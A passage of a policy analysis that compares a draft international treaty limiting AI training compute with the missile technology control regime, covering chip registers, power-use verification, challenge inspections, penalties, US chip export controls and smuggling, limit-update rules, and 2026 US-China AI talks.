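Monitors may detect a breach too late to stop it. A missile programme usually takes years and several test flights, which gives other governments time to respond. But Daley points out that monitors get no warning if they detect a prohibited training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model.

### What inspectors would learn

Advocates of a training limit generally think it would need inspectors, which the missile regime lacks, and they have proposed many checks. Under the draft, each member would have 120 days to register every cluster above the sixteen-chip line, with the location, type and, where possible, serial number of its chips. Members would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

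Inspectors would then need to find what a government had left out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking the suppliers of other specialised equipment that a secret data centre would have to buy, and searching satellite and infrared images. It also suggests copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear plants during construction to check that nobody is adding hidden rooms or pipes.

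*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes comparing a site's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. At 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including its server and cooling, 10,000 chips should draw about 14 megawatts. If the meter showed 16, inspectors would ask about the other two megawatts, which could power about 1,400 more chips. But the operator could hide some extra chips by running the declared ones at lower power.

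| Check | What else it would reveal | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Where a country's computing power is, which would help an enemy choose targets | Whether the register is complete |
| Electricity and building checks | A site's size and spare capacity | Whether they would catch a few hundred extra chips |
| Inspectors, cameras and slow cables at data centres | When a laboratory is busy, and which sites do military work | Whether they can reliably tell training from use when a government is cheating |
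| Review of code and data for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Trade secrets and personal data | Whether inspectors would recognise a disguised new method |
| Locks and monitors built into chips | Potentially very little | Whether they can withstand a government's engineers |

The mechanisms in the last row would solve many of the other problems, because governments could check chips remotely without sending foreigners into sensitive buildings. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms strong enough to resist states would take two to five years to develop. When they wrote in late 2025, that estimate was more than a year old, and they knew of no significant progress since. Until the technology works, they would rely on on-site inspectors or have the chips switched off.

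Daley doubts that better monitoring would make agreement easier. Missile silos are large, fixed and separate from civilian life, so satellites can count them without revealing much else. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector has to look closely at a legitimate business to find out. He places AI data centres between the two, because they are easy to see but the same building may serve shoppers, scientists and spies. Governments that fear spying will restrict access, which leaves more doubt about cheating, and opponents of the agreement will cite that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections. Better analysis tools won't necessarily end this cycle, because they also let inspectors infer more from the same data.

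In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from technical analysis. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspectors. Governments negotiating a training limit would face the same choice, and Daley recommends that their experts jointly test what each monitoring method detects and what information it leaks before anyone takes a position. He notes that scientists spent two decades developing the monitoring for a complete nuclear test ban, and says there is not that much time for AI.

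His argument applies even more strongly to the draft, because he assumes a milder agreement in which states only declare large runs and let others monitor them. It also applies more to some countries than to others, because the draft's technical body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A French or Japanese company that wanted to train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would have to open its code to inspectors from the two countries where its strongest competitors are based. The draft forbids inspectors to take data away, but they could still remember useful ideas.

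### Who could act on a breach?

If a member suspected a secret cluster, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and if the Executive Council agreed by consensus, the accused government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The United States could therefore block an inspection of an American site, and China could block one of a Chinese site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft cites as its model, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Even so, no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so a better voting rule might not be enough.

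The draft's penalties go far beyond anything in the missile regime. The council could call for sanctions or order a member to give up its chips. Any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking and military strikes on data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action. Scher and colleagues regard force as a last resort and cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 as a precedent. Such threats might deter a small country, but they would be dangerous if the evidence was wrong, as it was when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons Iraq did not have.

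Nobody could credibly threaten the United States or China in this way. If one of them cheated, the other's main response would be to resume training, which deters cheating only if both countries prefer neither training to both training. Scher and colleagues mention stronger arrangements that the draft leaves out, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips. No government has accepted anything like this for its own computers, and a hacker who gained control of the switches could shut down both countries' AI industries.

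### Chip suppliers in 2026 and missile suppliers in 1987

A state that cannot buy or make advanced chips can't do large training runs, whatever it thinks of the agreement. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and most AI chips come from a type of production line that probably exists at only two or three of its plants. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. The missile regime never had suppliers this concentrated. The missile trade was closer to this in 1987 than it is in 2026, but even then the Soviet Union and China, both major missile producers, were outside the regime.

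The draft would use this concentration to make chips easier for members to buy, a kind of benefit that the missile regime never offered. Sales of chips between members would have a presumption of approval. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's consensus, because a country could otherwise join, build its own chip industry and leave. The council could also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips to stop members from stockpiling them.

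Taiwan complicates this, because China does not recognise it as a state and would probably refuse to sign alongside it. The draft points to an arrangement in which Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspectors without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The larger difficulty is that governments have so far used their control of chips against China, and a training limit would need China's agreement. If China expected further embargoes, it would have good reason to build a chip supply chain that foreigners could not cut off or monitor.

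### Chip export controls since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The first rule covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the H800, which did AI calculations as fast as the H100 but exchanged data more slowly. It was designed to fall just below the limit, like an export missile with a 280 km range. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

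A year later the United States dropped the data-exchange test and instead measured chips by their total speed and their speed per square millimetre. Nvidia then designed a slower chip, the H20. American officials restricted that too in April 2025, allowed sales again within months in return for a share of the revenue, and in December agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that in November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence. President Trump has suggested that China might be able to buy the next generation, Blackwell, in two or three years, once it is no longer the best. A limit that rises as the best chips improve may preserve an American lead, but it does not hold China to a fixed level.

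Smugglers have also weakened the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That wide range shows how poorly outsiders can track chips today. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a single network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Even the lowest estimate matters for a training limit, because 10,000 H100s in one place could reach 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day.

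Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the United States announced a rule to stop this by requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. The exemption helps American cloud companies compete with local ones in those five countries, so the governments there have some reason to see the rule as commercial.

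The evidence on Chinese substitutes for Nvidia's chips is mixed. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce no more than 200,000 that year, a small fraction of Nvidia's output. TSMC had stopped supplying one Chinese customer in 2024 after a part it had made turned up in a Huawei AI processor, which suggests that Huawei still depended on foreign factories. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were building their own industry. He described that industry as "probably many years behind", though he has an interest in saying so because his government's policy depends on it. Beijing had also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips. Both points fit the experience of India, where officials used foreign embargoes to justify making missile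 parts at home.

The controls on chipmaking machines have probably achieved more, because allies joined in. The Dutch government stopped ASML from shipping its extreme ultraviolet machines to China in 2019, and in 2023 both the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of some older equipment. China can still make AI chips without these machines, but fewer of them and at higher cost. The missile regime also got its best results by withholding the means of production while a few friendly governments controlled them.

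### Who changes the numbers?

Consensus has protected the missile regime's limits but obstructed controls on chips. The Wassenaar Arrangement also works by consensus, and Russia is a member. In January 2024, the European Commission cited reports that Russia had blocked new controls there, according to the National Law Review (2026). The EU's control list mostly copied what the regimes agreed, so the blocked items stayed off that list too.

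The EU found a way round this. In May 2025 its member states confirmed that they had made matching commitments outside the regimes, and the Commission used these to add EU-only controls on quantum computers and very fast chips. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so an H100 scores about 15,800. The 2025 rule covers chips that score at least 6,000. A second set of controls, which took effect on 20 November 2026, adds data centre chips that score between 1,600 and 6,000 if the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres is at least 5.92. A chip that scores 5,000 on 800 square millimetres comes to 6.25 and needs a licence, while one with the same score on 1,000 square millimetres does not. This density test makes it harder to replace one large controlled chip with several small ones.

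This solution works for exports because each government can restrict its own companies, but it would do much less for a training limit. If Russia or China blocked a lower limit, the EU could still impose it on European developers, but they would fall further behind as developers elsewhere continued training under the old limit.

The draft therefore lets the director-general of a technical body lower the limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto on the council. Two vetoes are much easier to manage than the missile regime's 35, but a veto does more damage here because a compute limit loosens if nobody lowers it. A government that wanted a looser agreement could get one by blocking updates. If training efficiency triples each year and either country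 blocks every reduction for two years, the same legal limit allows a run with nine times the effective compute.

The draft's ban on efficiency research is meant to prevent this. An agreement could also lower the limit each year by an amount set in advance, unless both the United States and China voted to keep it unchanged. Neither government is likely to accept that easily, since either could then shrink the other's AI industry by withholding its vote.

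### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China are talking about AI but have not announced any talks about limiting it. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the American one says "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one says "AI". Trump uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, whereas the draft defines superintelligence as a system capable of destroying humanity. Negotiators would have to agree on what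 they were limiting before they discussed any numbers.

Describing the aims of the talks on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would check it.

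At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for more international cooperation and open-source AI, which would not limit training either. The disputes over chips remain unresolved. The two leaders are expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

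Scher and colleagues sketch steps towards their agreement, beginning with joint declarations, followed by secure communication channels, confidential exchanges about powerful systems and advance notice of very large training runs. Limits come only after these. The United States and China have taken parts of the first steps. They may be doing more in secret, as the G7 governments did when they negotiated the missile regime for almost four years, but Trump's remarks in Shenzhen give little reason to expect a hidden negotiation on limits.

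Requiring notice of large runs would ask much less of both countries, since they could keep training. Daley examines a similar agreement. He thinks it is most plausible while neither side can be sure that a temporary lead would last, because a government that expected to win outright would have no reason to warn its rival.
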